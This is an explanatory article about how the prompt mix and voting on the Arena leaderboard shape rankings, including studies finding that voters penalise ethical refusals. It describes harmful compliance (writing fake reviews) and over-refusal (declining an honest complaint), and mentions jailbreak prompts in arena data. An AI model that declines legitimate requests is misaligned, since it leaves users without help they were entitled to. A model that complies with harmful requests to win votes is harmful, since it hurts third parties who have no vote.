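# How the prompt mix of crowdsourced preference leaderboards shapes which safety behaviours get rewarded

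## How an arena turns prompts and votes into a ranking

A pairwise arena is a public website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A visitor types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site then estimates a score for each model from all the votes it has collected. The best-known example, Arena (earlier called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena), ranks large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) calls it the de facto standard for comparing these systems and says it has great influence on the press, the industry and academic research.

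Visitors to Arena ask whatever they like rather than choosing from a fixed list of questions, so the prompt mix, meaning the share of each kind of request, partly determines what the ranking measures. Most requests are harmless, but some ask for help that could hurt somebody, and developers have to decide whether their model should give that help, decline, or do something in between. How this decision affects the model's rank depends on how often such requests arrive and how the people who send them judge the answers.

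### From research project to company

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in spring 2023 through their research group, LMSYS. The first ranking, in LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), covered nine open models and used 4,700 votes collected over about a week. By January 2024, the site had about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, according to *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that sets out the method. The founders formed a company in 2025, according to AI Engineer's *AI model evaluation and leaderboards*, and LMArena announced $100 million in seed funding.

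Arena took its present name on 28 January 2026. In the announcement, it reported over 5 million monthly users in 150 countries and about 60 million conversations a month. The Next Web reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) that Arena's revenue had reached an annual rate of $100 million by June, eight months after it began selling evaluations. Arena now has separate rankings for images, video, search and other uses. Its text ranking of 22 November 2026 covers 427 models and is based on 9,241,799 votes (Arena, 2026).

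### One battle

Each comparison on Arena, called a battle, begins with an empty text box. Chiang and colleagues chose not to suggest prompts because they wanted varied requests that resemble real use. Once the visitor submits a prompt, the platform draws two models. Under the sampling rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, at least one of them must be publicly available. The other may be an unreleased model that a developer is testing under a codename. Most public models are equally likely to be drawn, but new and leading ones have higher odds.

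The two answers appear side by side without names. The visitor can continue the conversation with both models until one of them looks better, and then presses one of four buttons. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) lists them as "A is better", "B is better", "tie" and "both are bad". LMSYS added the last one on 29 April 2023, within days of opening the site. After the vote, the site shows the models' names and draws new models for the next prompt. Arena's *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode* still described this sequence in November 2026. Only votes that visitors cast before they see the names count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also pick the models themselves in other modes, but nothing they do there affects the scores.

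Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, examined 135,634 of these votes from April to July 2025. Visitors chose A in 35.8% of them, B in 36.7%, and one of the two buttons for no winner in the other 27.5%. A vote doesn't record the reason for the choice, so a visitor presses the same button whether they prefer an answer because it is more accurate, because it is longer, or because the other model declined.

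### From votes to ratings

The simplest ranking would list each model's share of wins. Singh and colleagues point out that this ignores the strength of the opponents a model happened to meet. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for paired comparisons. Each model m has a coefficient ξ_m, and the probability that m beats a rival n is

P(m beats n) = 1 / (1 + e^(ξ_n − ξ_m))

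A computer then searches for the coefficients that make the votes on record most probable. To get numbers in the range of chess ratings, the site rescales the coefficients. With R for the rescaled rating, the usual form of the formula is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with 1,527 points and its Gemini 4 Argon second with 1,520. The runner-up's score minus the leader's is −7, and 1 / (1 + 10^(−7/400)) is 0.51, so the formula predicts that the leader wins 51 of every 100 battles between them. Against the fifteenth-placed model, which had 1,493 points, the leader would win about 55. The top scores are so close that a small change in how visitors vote or what they ask can reorder the models.

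Published accounts disagree about whether the rating scale uses base 10 or base e, though the choice does not change the order of the models. *DSArena* (2026), which describes a similar ranking for data-science agents, derives the base-10 formula and notes that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate. *GenAI Arena* (2024), whose designers followed Chatbot Arena, uses the same formula for image and video models. But *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) uses base e, which makes the same lead a 73% win rate. A technical post by Arena describes multiplying the coefficients by 400 and adding 1,000, which implies base e if those coefficients are the ξ of the first formula. The launch post of 2023 specified base 10, and a rough check favours it. In LMSYS's table of December 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo led the company's older GPT-3.5-Turbo by 105 points, which predicts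 a win rate of 65% in base 10 and 57% in base e. In Chiang and colleagues' sample of battles between the two, visitors preferred GPT-4-Turbo 76% of the time, which is higher than both predictions but closer to the base-10 one.

The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts both players' ratings after every game and gives recent games more weight. LMSYS replaced it with Bradley–Terry in December 2023, in a second post under the title *Chatbot Arena* (2023). LMSYS explained that most language models, unlike chess players, do not change between games, and that the whole record of votes was available. Under the new method, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss, and the order of the votes does not affect the ratings.

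The coefficients have no absolute level, since adding the same number to all of them leaves every predicted win rate unchanged. The ranking therefore cannot show how satisfied visitors are with the models overall. Chen and colleagues studied 1,260,967 votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed, and found that the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In 2024, when most of the votes came in, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend. Visitors had become harder to satisfy, but the ranking did not reflect this. Similarly, if two models both give dangerous help, or both decline a harmless request, a "both are bad" vote counts at most as evidence that they are alike.

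Some pairs of models meet more often than others, so when Arena fits its scores, it weights each vote in inverse proportion to the chance of drawing that pair. According to Arena's policy page, this keeps the scores unbiased whatever sampling probabilities the platform sets. That is true for the pairing of models, but the equation in Chiang and colleagues has no corresponding weight for prompts, so the scores average over whatever mix of requests visitors send.

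The published margins of error do not account for the mix of prompts either. Arena lists a model only after at least 1,000 votes and gives it a "rank spread", the best and worst rank compatible with the confidence intervals around all the scores. *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's release of its ranking code, includes an example with data from 2025. The top model had 1,124 points, with an interval of 1,118 to 1,131. The second had 1,098, with an interval of 1,082 to 1,114. That interval overlapped those of the next four models, so the second model's rank spread among the ten models in the example was 2 to 6. More votes narrow these intervals, but even a million votes on coding questions would give a precise rating only for coding questions.

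### The prompts and the judge

An arena score is an average over the prompts that visitors happen to send. Let w_k be the share of prompts of kind k, and p_k the rate at which model A beats model B on that kind. A's overall win rate is the sum of w_k × p_k over all kinds, so it can change when the shares change, even if both models stay the same.

The mix of prompts can change the size of a model's lead. Chiang and colleagues took 30 prompts from each of several topics and compared answers from GPT-4 with answers from Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. An LLM judge, a language model that grades answers in place of a person, picked the winners. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% of those on film recommendations. In an arena that received only these two kinds of prompt in equal shares, GPT-4 would win 75% of its battles and lead by about 190 points. If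 nine in ten prompts were about films, it would win 57.6% and lead by about 54 points. The real site receives hundreds of kinds of request, and programming is the largest group. Jung and colleagues found that the order of the models there varies from one subset of prompts to another.

Changing the judge can shift the result just as much. Chiang and colleagues also asked graduate students to judge 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 13B again. The students didn't know which model was which, and they checked facts with a search engine before voting. The original visitors had preferred GPT-4-Turbo in 81.2% of the battles, while one student preferred it in 89.4% and another in 86.9%. The visitors' votes correspond to a lead of about 254 points, and the first student's to about 370. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual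 errors. They still considered the quality of the visitors' votes decent, since visitors agreed with the two students in 73% and 78% of cases, compared with 90% agreement between the students.

Any ranking of this type depends on which prompts go in and who judges the answers. LMSYS's launch post compared evaluation methods on these two points. HELM, an academic test suite, takes its questions from existing datasets and uses a program to grade the answers. In the evaluation of Vicuna, an early open chatbot, GPT-4 wrote the questions and graded the answers. Chatbot Arena was the only method in the comparison in which users did both.

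### Refusals, compliance and people without a vote

Letting the person who asks also judge the answers makes sense for most requests, but it works less well when the answer affects other people. Someone who wants a recipe or an explanation of a tax form knows what they were after, and hardly anyone else has a stake in the answer. LMArena presents this arrangement as a strength, because visitors evaluate answers to their own prompts out of genuine interest and without pay.

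Suppose a café owner asks three models for ten five-star reviews, each in the voice of a different invented customer. The first declines because they would mislead diners. This is an ethical refusal, a refusal on grounds of safety, law or morality. (A technical refusal is due to a lack of ability or information, as when the owner asks how many people walked past the café this morning and the model has no such data.) The second model writes the ten reviews. This is harmful compliance, which means giving real help with a request the model should have declined. The third explains in general terms what readers look for in a review and suggests asking real customers for reviews, but writes none. This is partial compliance, which answers the request in outline but leaves out the part that could do harm.

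Over-refusal means declining a request the model could have answered without real risk. For example, a customer who did eat at the café wants help wording an honest complaint about cold soup, and the model declines because reviews can damage a business. Its reply might be almost identical to the ethical refusal the owner received. The two cases can be distinguished only by the request, and people will not always agree on how risky a request is.

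In an arena, only the person who makes a request votes on the answers, so the people a harmful answer would hurt have no say. The café owner votes on the answer to the first request, but the diners who would read the invented reviews and the rival café across the street do not. The owner need not vote for the model that wrote the reviews. Some visitors send dubious requests only to see what happens and may well reward the model that declines, but how often voters do this has to be measured.

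A safety test can differ from an arena in its prompts, its judges or both. A tester could collect several hundred requests for deceptive reviews and let ordinary visitors vote on the answers, which changes only the prompts. Or the tester could keep the prompts that visitors actually sent and have trained graders judge the answers using a written policy on deception. A conventional safety test changes both, with dangerous requests chosen by specialists and a fixed rule for grading the replies. A model can therefore rank high in an arena and do badly on such a test without the two results conflicting. Visitors may rarely have sent such requests, or they may have sent them and liked the answers, and these two explanations call for different remedies. Chiang and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that their study concentrated on helpfulness and overlooked safety, and they saw a need for a parallel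 mechanism to evaluate safety.

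## What people ask in arenas and what they seldom ask

Measuring how often arena visitors send the kind of request found in safety tests requires looking at the prompts themselves. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have sorted arena prompts by topic, and the platform's founders have run prompts through a moderation classifier, a program that marks text as possibly unsafe. The results show fairly clearly how common programming requests are, but are much less clear about dangerous, medical or legal ones.

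### The main topics

In the most detailed recent analysis, Jung and colleagues examined 135,634 votes that the platform collected on 53 models between 17 April and 25 July 2025.

Sorting so many prompts by hand was impractical, so Jung and colleagues used language models for most of the work. GPT-5 mini first described each prompt's subject and purpose in 12 to 20 words, which kept the later steps from grouping prompts only because they used the same words. Another OpenAI model turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then divided the embeddings into 400 clusters. More clusters would have been more specific, but each would have contained fewer votes, making the margins of error too wide to show differences between models. GPT-5.2 then proposed broader headings, which Jung and colleagues revised by hand,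 adding 10% of the headings and moving 13% of the clusters. The resulting hierarchy had 8 top-level categories, 53 mid-level categories and the 400 clusters.

About 30% of the prompts concern programming and software development. Jung and colleagues take this as a sign that the dataset reflects the needs of software developers and AI practitioners more than those of users in general. Over 1,000 prompts consist only of a greeting such as "hi there". Another 205 are versions of the question of how many r's are in "strawberry", which people share as a test of models.

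The greetings make up only about 0.7% of the data, and the two answers often hardly differed, but visitors picked a winner in 79% of these battles, compared with 72.5% in the dataset as a whole. A win on "hi there" counts as much as a win on a question about medicine.

Arena prompts can be described as either diverse or heavily skewed, because programming breaks up into many small clusters. In an earlier analysis, Chiang and colleagues at LMSYS found 600 clusters in the data up to January 2024, the largest with about 1% of the prompts, and called the distribution diverse. Basic Python, SQL databases and C++ multithreading were separate clusters with 0.2% to 0.3% each, whereas poetry was one cluster with 1.1%. Jung and colleagues call the distribution in their data heavily skewed. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), which sorted Chatbot Arena prompts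 into 3,012 topics, also found a heavy bias towards technical subjects such as computer science. Arts and humanities accounted for 17.48% of its data.

The type of arena affects the mix too. *Search Arena* (2025) describes battles between models that can search the web, with 11,650 users in 136 countries. The most common topics among the English prompts were technology comparisons (22.0%), market analysis (12.3%) and entertainment characters (10.6%).

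The mix on the main text arena has also changed over time. In January 2024, 77% of conversations were in English. By mid-2025 the share was only slightly more than half, according to LMArena (2025), which also reports increases in coding prompts and in "hard" prompts, which made up about a third. The share of prompts labelled as instruction following fell, but mostly because LMArena had switched to a language model that applied this label more strictly. The labels LMArena lists for the dataset cover coding, mathematics, creative writing, instruction following and hard prompts, but not sensitive or unsafe requests, so researchers who want to study those have to find them first.

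Follow-up questions also affect the scores. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session, and the longest session had 118. After each vote, the site gives the next two models the winning answer as part of the conversation. If a visitor prefers a model that complied with a dangerous request to one that declined, the next two models start from a conversation in which an assistant has already complied. When LMArena included follow-ups in its analysis, the scores of all Gemini models fell and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet rose, but LMArena did not analyse refusals separately.

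### Rankings within a topic

A skewed mix of prompts would matter little if every topic produced the same ranking. To test this, Jung and colleagues ranked the models by win rate in each mid-level category, excluding ties. They then compared each ranking with the overall one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and 0 when they are unrelated.

Three categories had correlations above 0.93: applied engineering, home maintenance, and servers and storage. Data processing and analysis had the lowest correlation, at 0.60. Web frontends (the parts of a website that users see) had 0.70, and simple queries and quick facts had 0.76.

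A model outside the overall top 20 can still rank among the best for a particular task, such as data processing. The dataset includes eight of Anthropic's Claude models, and none ranks in the overall top 20, but three are in the top five for data processing. A company that considered only the overall top 20 would therefore have missed three of the five highest-ranked models for that task. When Jung and colleagues asked a language model why visitors had preferred the winning answers, its explanations consistently mentioned correctness and precision in handling structured data. These explanations are weaker evidence than the ranking, because the model was told which answer had won before it was asked for reasons.

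Some of the variation between categories may be due to chance. In a category with few votes, the win rates are unreliable, which lowers the correlation even if visitors apply the same standards everywhere. Raw win rates also ignore how strong a model's opponents were. Jung and colleagues dealt with the first problem by smoothing, which pulls extreme results from small samples towards the average. They also repeated the sorting twice for each of six cluster counts, from 100 to 600, and checked which prompts fell into the categories that matched the overall ranking most or least closely. The runs agreed on 86% of the prompts, so the pattern does not depend much on where the algorithm drew the boundaries.

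The same could happen with dangerous requests. A model might do much better or worse on them than on other prompts, but this would barely affect its overall ranking as long as such requests are rare. The study reports no correlation for dangerous requests, and none of its top-level categories is specifically for them, so a request for a phishing email would probably be grouped with other writing or programming prompts.

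### Flagged, political, medical and legal prompts

Sensitive prompts are easiest to count when a moderation classifier flags them as possibly unsafe. Chiang and colleagues used OpenAI's classifier, which flagged 3% of the requests sent to the arena in its first nine months.

*LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), a larger dataset from the same website, contains a million conversations with 25 models from April to August 2023. Some are arena battles, but in others the visitor chatted with one model of their choice. Almost half are with Vicuna-13B, the site's default. OpenAI's classifier flagged at least one message in 54,427 of the conversations, or 5.4%. Of these, 62% involved sexual content, 39% harassment, 17% violence, 7% hate and 1.6% self-harm (a conversation can fall under several headings). Zheng and colleagues also sorted a sample of 100,000 English conversations into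 20 clusters, three of which consisted of unsafe topics.

The true share of unsafe conversations is probably higher, because Zheng and colleagues found many potentially harmful conversations that the classifier had missed. They built a small test from messages that one version of the classifier had failed to flag. The next version scored 0.36 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms, while GPT-4 scored 0.71.

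The flagged 3% also includes some requests that a model could safely answer and leaves out some that it should refuse. The breakdown by Zheng and colleagues has no heading for fraud, malicious software or weapons. A classifier with only the headings it does have would probably pass the café owner's request for ten invented reviews, but might well flag a love scene in a novel.

The best figures on political prompts come from Jung and colleagues. Their category for history and geopolitics contains 2,895 prompts (2.1% of the dataset). By majority vote, three language models classified 1,158 of these (0.85% of the dataset) as involving a political or historical dispute, which is about the same as the number of bare greetings. This count is a minimum because it excludes contested prompts about religion, ethics or public policy, which belong to other categories.

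When a subject draws so few prompts, its ranking can depend on the tastes of a few people who care about it. *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026) compared the interests of the 115 most active Chatbot Arena users in its data. One user asked mostly about history, government and civilisations, with prompts that formed only four main clusters, while another's prompts covered more than 20 topics.

Medical and legal prompts do occur. Chiang and colleagues mention medical queries among their clusters, and Jung and colleagues have mid-level categories for medical and clinical analysis, health and wellness, and legal and compliance questions. Neither study gives a percentage for any of them. An average mid-level category in the 2025 data would have about 2,600 prompts, or 1.9%, but the categories vary widely in size.

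Topic analyses are poorly suited to finding the rarest requests. In the 2024 study, the algorithm formed a cluster only if it found at least 32 similar prompts. The clusters in the 2025 study have 339 prompts on average. If a dozen visitors had asked for help with a chemical weapon, their prompts would probably have ended up in a cluster of ordinary chemistry questions.

### Rare compared with what?

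Whether sensitive prompts are underrepresented in arenas depends on the comparison. They could be rarer there than in ordinary chatbot use or in safety tests, or rarer than their possible consequences would justify.

Flagged content is not clearly rarer in the arena than in ordinary use. In *sharetrawl*, a dataset of chatbot conversations collected from links, OpenAI's classifier, one of several applied to individual turns, flagged 2.79% of the turns it scored. This is close to the 3% that Chiang and colleagues reported for the arena.

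| Data | Unit | Classifier | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, arena to January 2024 | visitors' requests | OpenAI | 3% |
| Zheng and colleagues, arena and other chats, 2023 | whole conversations | OpenAI | 5.4% |
| *sharetrawl* | turns | OpenAI (newer version) | 2.79% |
| *sharetrawl* | turns | Llama Guard 3 | 4.80% |
| *sharetrawl* | turns | Detoxify | 1.69% |

The 5.4% is hard to compare with the other figures because the units differ. It is a share of conversations, and a conversation counts as flagged if any message in it does, so longer conversations are more likely to be flagged. Conversations in Zheng and colleagues' dataset average two exchanges, or four messages. If the flagged ones are of average length, the share of flagged messages must be between 1.4% (one message in each) and 5.4% (all four). The 2.79% from *sharetrawl* falls within this range.

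The choice of classifier has a larger effect than the choice of dataset. Within *sharetrawl*, Llama Guard flagged almost three times the share of turns that Detoxify did. Conversations shared by link are also not a neutral sample of ordinary use, since people may be reluctant to share their most private chats, and the arena figures are old. There could be a moderate difference in either direction that these figures don't show, but they don't support the idea that arena visitors avoid unsafe topics.

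A comparison within Zheng and colleagues' data supports the same conclusion. For seven of the models, they counted the conversations in which the visitor's own messages were flagged. The combined share for six of these models was 3.4%, again close to the arena's 3%. For Vicuna-33B it was 22.8%, and most of the flagged content was sexual. Visitors who could choose their model may have taken such requests to one they expected to comply, although the count also includes copies of the same prompt. Visitors can't choose their model in an anonymous battle, so those who want a particular kind of forbidden content have a reason to go elsewhere.

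Even the emphasis on programming may be less unusual than it looks. Zheng and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which programming was the most common use of ChatGPT, and Jung and colleagues note a similar emphasis in other collections of chatbot conversations. But people who publish or donate their chats may also be more technical than the average user.

The prompt mix looks different when prompts are judged by how much harm a bad answer can do. A poor film recommendation wastes an evening, but a bad answer to somebody thinking about suicide can contribute to a death. In the data of Zheng and colleagues, 863 conversations in a million (0.09%) were flagged for self-harm. If battles contain the same share, self-harm conversations have about an eighth of the total weight that bare greetings had in 2025. Most people would find this proportion wrong for a measure of safety. But correcting it requires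 deciding how much worse one kind of harm is than another, and a sample of visitors can't provide that judgment.

Safety tests, by contrast, consist entirely or almost entirely of sensitive requests. *Dual Standards* (Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues, 2026) used 100 statements, with 20 each on sexuality and gender, religion, political ideologies, hate speech, and other topics such as violence, drugs and crime. Such requests are a small minority in arenas, and the mix of topics differs too. Sexual content appears in 62% of the flagged conversations in the 2023 data, whereas sexuality and gender make up a fifth of this test.

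Arena traffic nevertheless contains enough difficult requests for a safety test. Zheng and colleagues selected 50 conversations with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and gave them to six models. OpenAI's classifier flagged the fewest replies from Llama 2 13B (16%) and the most from Alpaca 13B (74%), an early open model with no safety training. Arena later drew 735 harmful requests from 180,000 conversations for a separate safety ranking.

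Arena's vote total has grown so much that there may now be enough votes on flagged requests to rank models on those requests alone. In January 2024, the average model had about 8,000 votes. The 3% from flagged requests would be 240, far below the 1,000 votes that Arena now requires before it lists a model. The text ranking of November 2026 has 9.2 million votes on 427 models, or about 43,000 per model, since each vote concerns two models. If 3% of requests are still flagged and their votes count, the average model has about 1,300 votes on them, enough for a separate score. Flagged requests carry little weight in the overall score, but Arena probably has enough of them to study.

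### How sensitive prompts drop out

A prompt affects the ranking only if a user sends it, the platform accepts it, the user votes, and the platform counts the vote. Sensitive prompts can drop out at each of these steps.

Some questions may be rare in arenas because of who visits. Chiang and colleagues expected their users to be mainly hobbyists and researchers keen to try the latest models, and they warned that prompts from a chat website might not resemble those from specialised or commercial uses. Arena now describes its community as including AI enthusiasts, students, developers and everyday users. The greetings and the strawberry question suggest that many visitors still come to test models rather than to get help. Someone who wants advice about a lump in the breast or an eviction notice has little reason to ask two anonymous models and then grade their answers.

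Visitors see several privacy warnings. Arena recommends leaving sensitive information out of conversations and says it may share them in public research datasets and with model developers, after removing details that identify the visitor. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* let developers who tested an unreleased model receive samples of up to 20% of the votes. The current leaderboard policy, dated 30 April (Arena, 2026), still provides for sharing data periodically.

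Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), last updated on 23 February, forbids visitors to enter personal information such as medical or financial details. It also states that visitors have no expectation of privacy and that the companies whose models receive the prompts may not have to keep them confidential. Visitors can ask what a high potassium level means in general, but they break the rules if they paste in their blood test results and ask what those mean. The general question gives the models fewer details to interpret correctly or incorrectly.

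The number of people these warnings put off is unknown, but users of other services report something similar about content filters. According to the University of Chicago's *Moderation at the Crossroads*, fiction writers complained that violence was blocked in historical and fantasy stories, and one user described being afraid to trigger "arbitrary warnings" and then not using the tool. These accounts concern generative AI in general, so they show that such an effect is possible in arenas but not how large it is.

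The terms also restrict what visitors may ask, forbidding sexual, offensive, deceptive or fraudulent content and anything that depicts or supports violence or self-harm. Read literally, they rule out the café owner's invented reviews, a battle scene in a novel, and a message from someone describing their own self-harm. They cover both requests that a model should decline and harmless ones that an overcautious model declines by mistake. If Arena enforced them strictly, the ranking would contain hardly any evidence about ethical refusals or over-refusals.

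However, Arena may not enforce its rules strictly. It reserves the right to screen, refuse or remove any content but accepts no obligation to do so. In the early years, the platform ran OpenAI's classifier on conversations to prevent misuse. Chiang and colleagues write that it flagged unsafe content, but flagged content was not necessarily blocked. The million conversations that Zheng and colleagues published include tens of thousands of flagged ones. At least in 2023, then, many such prompts reached the models.

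In 2024, the platform used keywords to remove conversations that mentioned a model or its developer, so a prompt could get an answer and still not count. This rule may affect refusals more than other answers. If a model declined by citing "OpenAI's usage policies", the filter would remove the whole conversation, including the vote, but it would keep the vote if the model complied or declined without naming itself or its developer. Chiang and colleagues do not report how often this happened.

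Arena's terms prohibit false, excessive and bad-faith votes. To find abnormal voters, Chiang and colleagues tried a statistical test that compares a visitor's votes with earlier votes on the same pairs of models. In a trial with 25 abnormal and 25 normal visitors, one setting caught 13 of the abnormal visitors and wrongly flagged 1 normal one. Because the test flags people who vote differently from the rest, it might also flag visitors who consistently reward cautious answers if most others punish such answers. The trial was too small to show whether this happens.

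Removing duplicates can also change the prompt mix. Two of the 20 clusters found by Zheng and colleagues contained many prompts made from the same template, and scripts may have submitted these prompts in bulk. Deleting such copies makes a ranking harder to distort, but people also tend to reuse jailbreaks that work, so a strict filter would reduce many attempts with the same jailbreak to one. The dataset released in 2025 still contained near-copies, including 205 versions of the strawberry question.

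Finally, the published data may contain fewer sensitive prompts than the data behind the ranking. When LMSYS (2023) released 33,000 battles, it tagged conversations flagged by the moderation classifier and kept at least some of them, but it tried to remove every conversation containing identifying information. Questions about a visitor's illness or lawsuit are more likely than questions about Python to include a name, date of birth or address, so they are probably removed more often. Votes on the removed questions can still affect the ranking, but researchers who rely on the released data cannot study them.

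### Programming interface and consumer website

Even when a sensitive prompt makes it through, the arena may not test the product most people use. Developers usually offer a model both through a programming interface, or API, for other companies' software and through a website or app for the public, such as ChatGPT. The consumer product can have extra safeguards around the model. OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* explains that the company scans prompts and answers in ChatGPT and may warn the user or block the reply. OpenAI's *Moderation* describes a separate classifier that software developers can use to enforce their own rules.

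Lipphardt and colleagues tested whether models answer differently through the API and the website. In one week of October 2025, they sent their 100 statements to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5, once through each route, which gave them 400 answers. Two of the researchers judged together which answer in each pair was more moderated, meaning more restricted or filtered. GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged the same pairs separately.

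The researchers, GPT-4o and Claude all found more moderation on the websites than through the APIs, but they disagreed widely about how much. The researchers judged Gemini's website answer more moderated in 6 of 100 pairs and its API answer more moderated in 4. For ChatGPT, their counts were 3 and 1. GPT-4o's counts were 18 and 9 for Gemini, and 18 and 13 for ChatGPT. Claude's were 42 and 6 for Gemini, and 78 and 5 for ChatGPT. A classifier that rated each answer separately marked 86% of ChatGPT's website answers as moderated, but only 26% of its API answers. For Gemini, it marked more of the API answers as moderated (89%) than the website answers (78%).

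The conclusion that websites are consistently more restrictive is therefore stronger than the evidence. When people did the counting, the difference was two statements in a hundred for each company. The language models' judgements about moderation agreed only slightly with the researchers', and one model often marked a difference where the researchers marked none. Lipphardt and colleagues also collected only one answer to each statement through the website and one through the API, although a model's answers can vary between attempts. Through the API, they gave the model a short instruction as a system prompt, a message that sets up its behaviour, but on the website they typed the same words before the statement, which alone could have changed some answers.

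Answer length differed more clearly. Gemini's answers were 34% longer through the API than on the website, while ChatGPT's were 98% longer on the website. The companies evidently set up their APIs and websites differently, and a visitor comparing two answers in an arena will notice length even when the topic is harmless.

According to its terms, Arena shows the "raw output" of other companies' AI services, which suggests that it reaches them through an API rather than through the consumer websites. The safeguards that OpenAI or Google build into their own apps therefore do not affect the comparison. Any filter that Arena adds in front of the models applies to both sides of a battle.

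Where a developer puts its safeguards can therefore affect its ranking. Suppose two companies both prevent their consumer apps from writing fraudulent reviews. One has trained its model to decline, and the other relies on a filter on its website. In an arena, where that filter is absent, the first model declines the café owner's request and the second writes the reviews.

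## How voters judge refusals and cautious answers

When one of the two models in a battle declines the request, the visitor usually votes for the other answer or for neither. The most detailed figures come from Stefan Pasch's *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (2025), which sorted the answers from nearly 50,000 Chatbot Arena battles by whether the model had declined, and on what grounds, then compared how often each kind won.

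### Finding the refusals

Pasch started with 57,477 battles between models from 2023 and 2024 and kept the 49,938 in which the visitor sent a single prompt before voting. In longer conversations, visitors may rephrase a request or try to talk a model out of its refusal, so their votes may not be based on the first reply alone.

The remaining 99,876 replies fall into five groups. Two are the ethical and technical refusals described earlier, and two are ethical and technical disclaimers, in which the model raises a concern but attempts the task anyway. For example, when a user asks for a betting formula to recover losses, the model writes that it does not encourage gambling and then supplies formulas. The fifth group is normal answers, which covers everything else. Pasch classed refusals that gave both ethical and technical reasons as ethical, and counted a reply that declined the task as a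 refusal even if it suggested a harmless alternative.

Pasch searched for battles containing phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot", found about 6,700, and labelled 3,500 replies from them by hand to train a classifier. As a check, GPT-4 Turbo labelled the same replies. Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.67, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Pasch reviewed 50 of the disagreements and found the hand label correct in 49. Pasch then trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used for sorting text, on the hand labels. It correctly classified 88% of the replies in a held-out test set.

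The 88% comes from a sample in which 17% of the replies were ethical refusals. In the full dataset, under 3% are, so false positives would make up a larger share of the replies labelled as ethical refusals. If the classifier mislabelled only 1% of normal answers this way, about 870 of the 2,655 replies it labelled as ethical refusals would be wrong. Because normal answers win far more often than refusals, these errors would make refusals look more popular than they are.

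### Win rates

| Kind of reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.16% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.24% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.74% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.66% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Technical refusal | 3.21% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Ethical refusals won 8% of their battles. Against normal answers, they won 4%, compared with 13% for technical refusals.

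The high share of ties has at least two sources. If both models decline, the visitor has little to choose between. Visitors may also reject a refusal and a poor answer together, and Pasch's figures do not separate "tie" from "both are bad". The battle log that Chen and colleagues used to study rising standards allows a rough estimate of the "both are bad" share, because it marks battles with a refusal. About 5% of its 1.26 million votes carry this mark. "Both are bad" made up 17.1% of all votes and 16.6% of votes in unmarked battles, which implies about a quarter of votes in battles with a refusal. Many of the ties are therefore probably not signs that visitors found a refusal acceptable.

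Pasch suggests that ethical refusals do worse than technical ones because they seem to judge the user, whereas a missing data feed is nobody's fault. That may be right, but voters also compare the two kinds of refusal with different answers. The alternative to an ethical refusal is often exactly what the visitor wanted. But if someone asks for today's gold price and neither model can look it up, a voter who rejects an honest technical refusal gets an invented number instead.

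### What the regression can show

Pasch then used a linear regression to separate the effect of declining from other differences between the replies. The regression predicts whether a reply won from the kind of reply, its length, its similarity in meaning to the prompt, the model that wrote it, and the same information about the opposing reply. Compared with a normal answer, an ethical refusal came with a win rate 37 percentage points lower and a loss rate 32 points higher. A technical refusal came with a win rate 21 points lower and a loss rate 16 points higher.

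The 37-point penalty is larger than the 28-point gap between 36% and 8%, probably because refusals often meet other refusals, which are easy opponents, and the regression adjusts for that. The penalty is not a literal drop from the normal win rate, since 36 minus 37 is below zero, an impossible value that a linear model can produce. Pasch's follow-up paper, which uses the same battles but does not adjust for which model wrote the reply, puts the penalty at 32 points.

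Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, found a similar result with a quite different method, without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that breaks the difference between two answers into a few recognisable features, and had a language model describe each feature in words. They left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding. In the LMArena data, refusing the request had the strongest effect of any feature, lowering the win rate by 31 points after adjustment for length. Avoiding sexual or intimate roleplay lowered it by 14.

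None of these figures measures how much a model would gain by refusing less. That would require an experiment in which some visitors see a refusal and others see a helpful reply from the same model to the same prompt, with the opposing answer unchanged. In the arena, people who send the prompts that models decline may be unusual. Some are testing the limits and expect a refusal, while others are annoyed because they asked for something innocent. Both answers in a battle share the prompt, so an awkward prompt alone can't make one of them lose, but it can affect how much the visitor minds a refusal. Refusals also tend to have stock wording and a lecturing tone, which Pasch's controls for length and similarity only partly capture.

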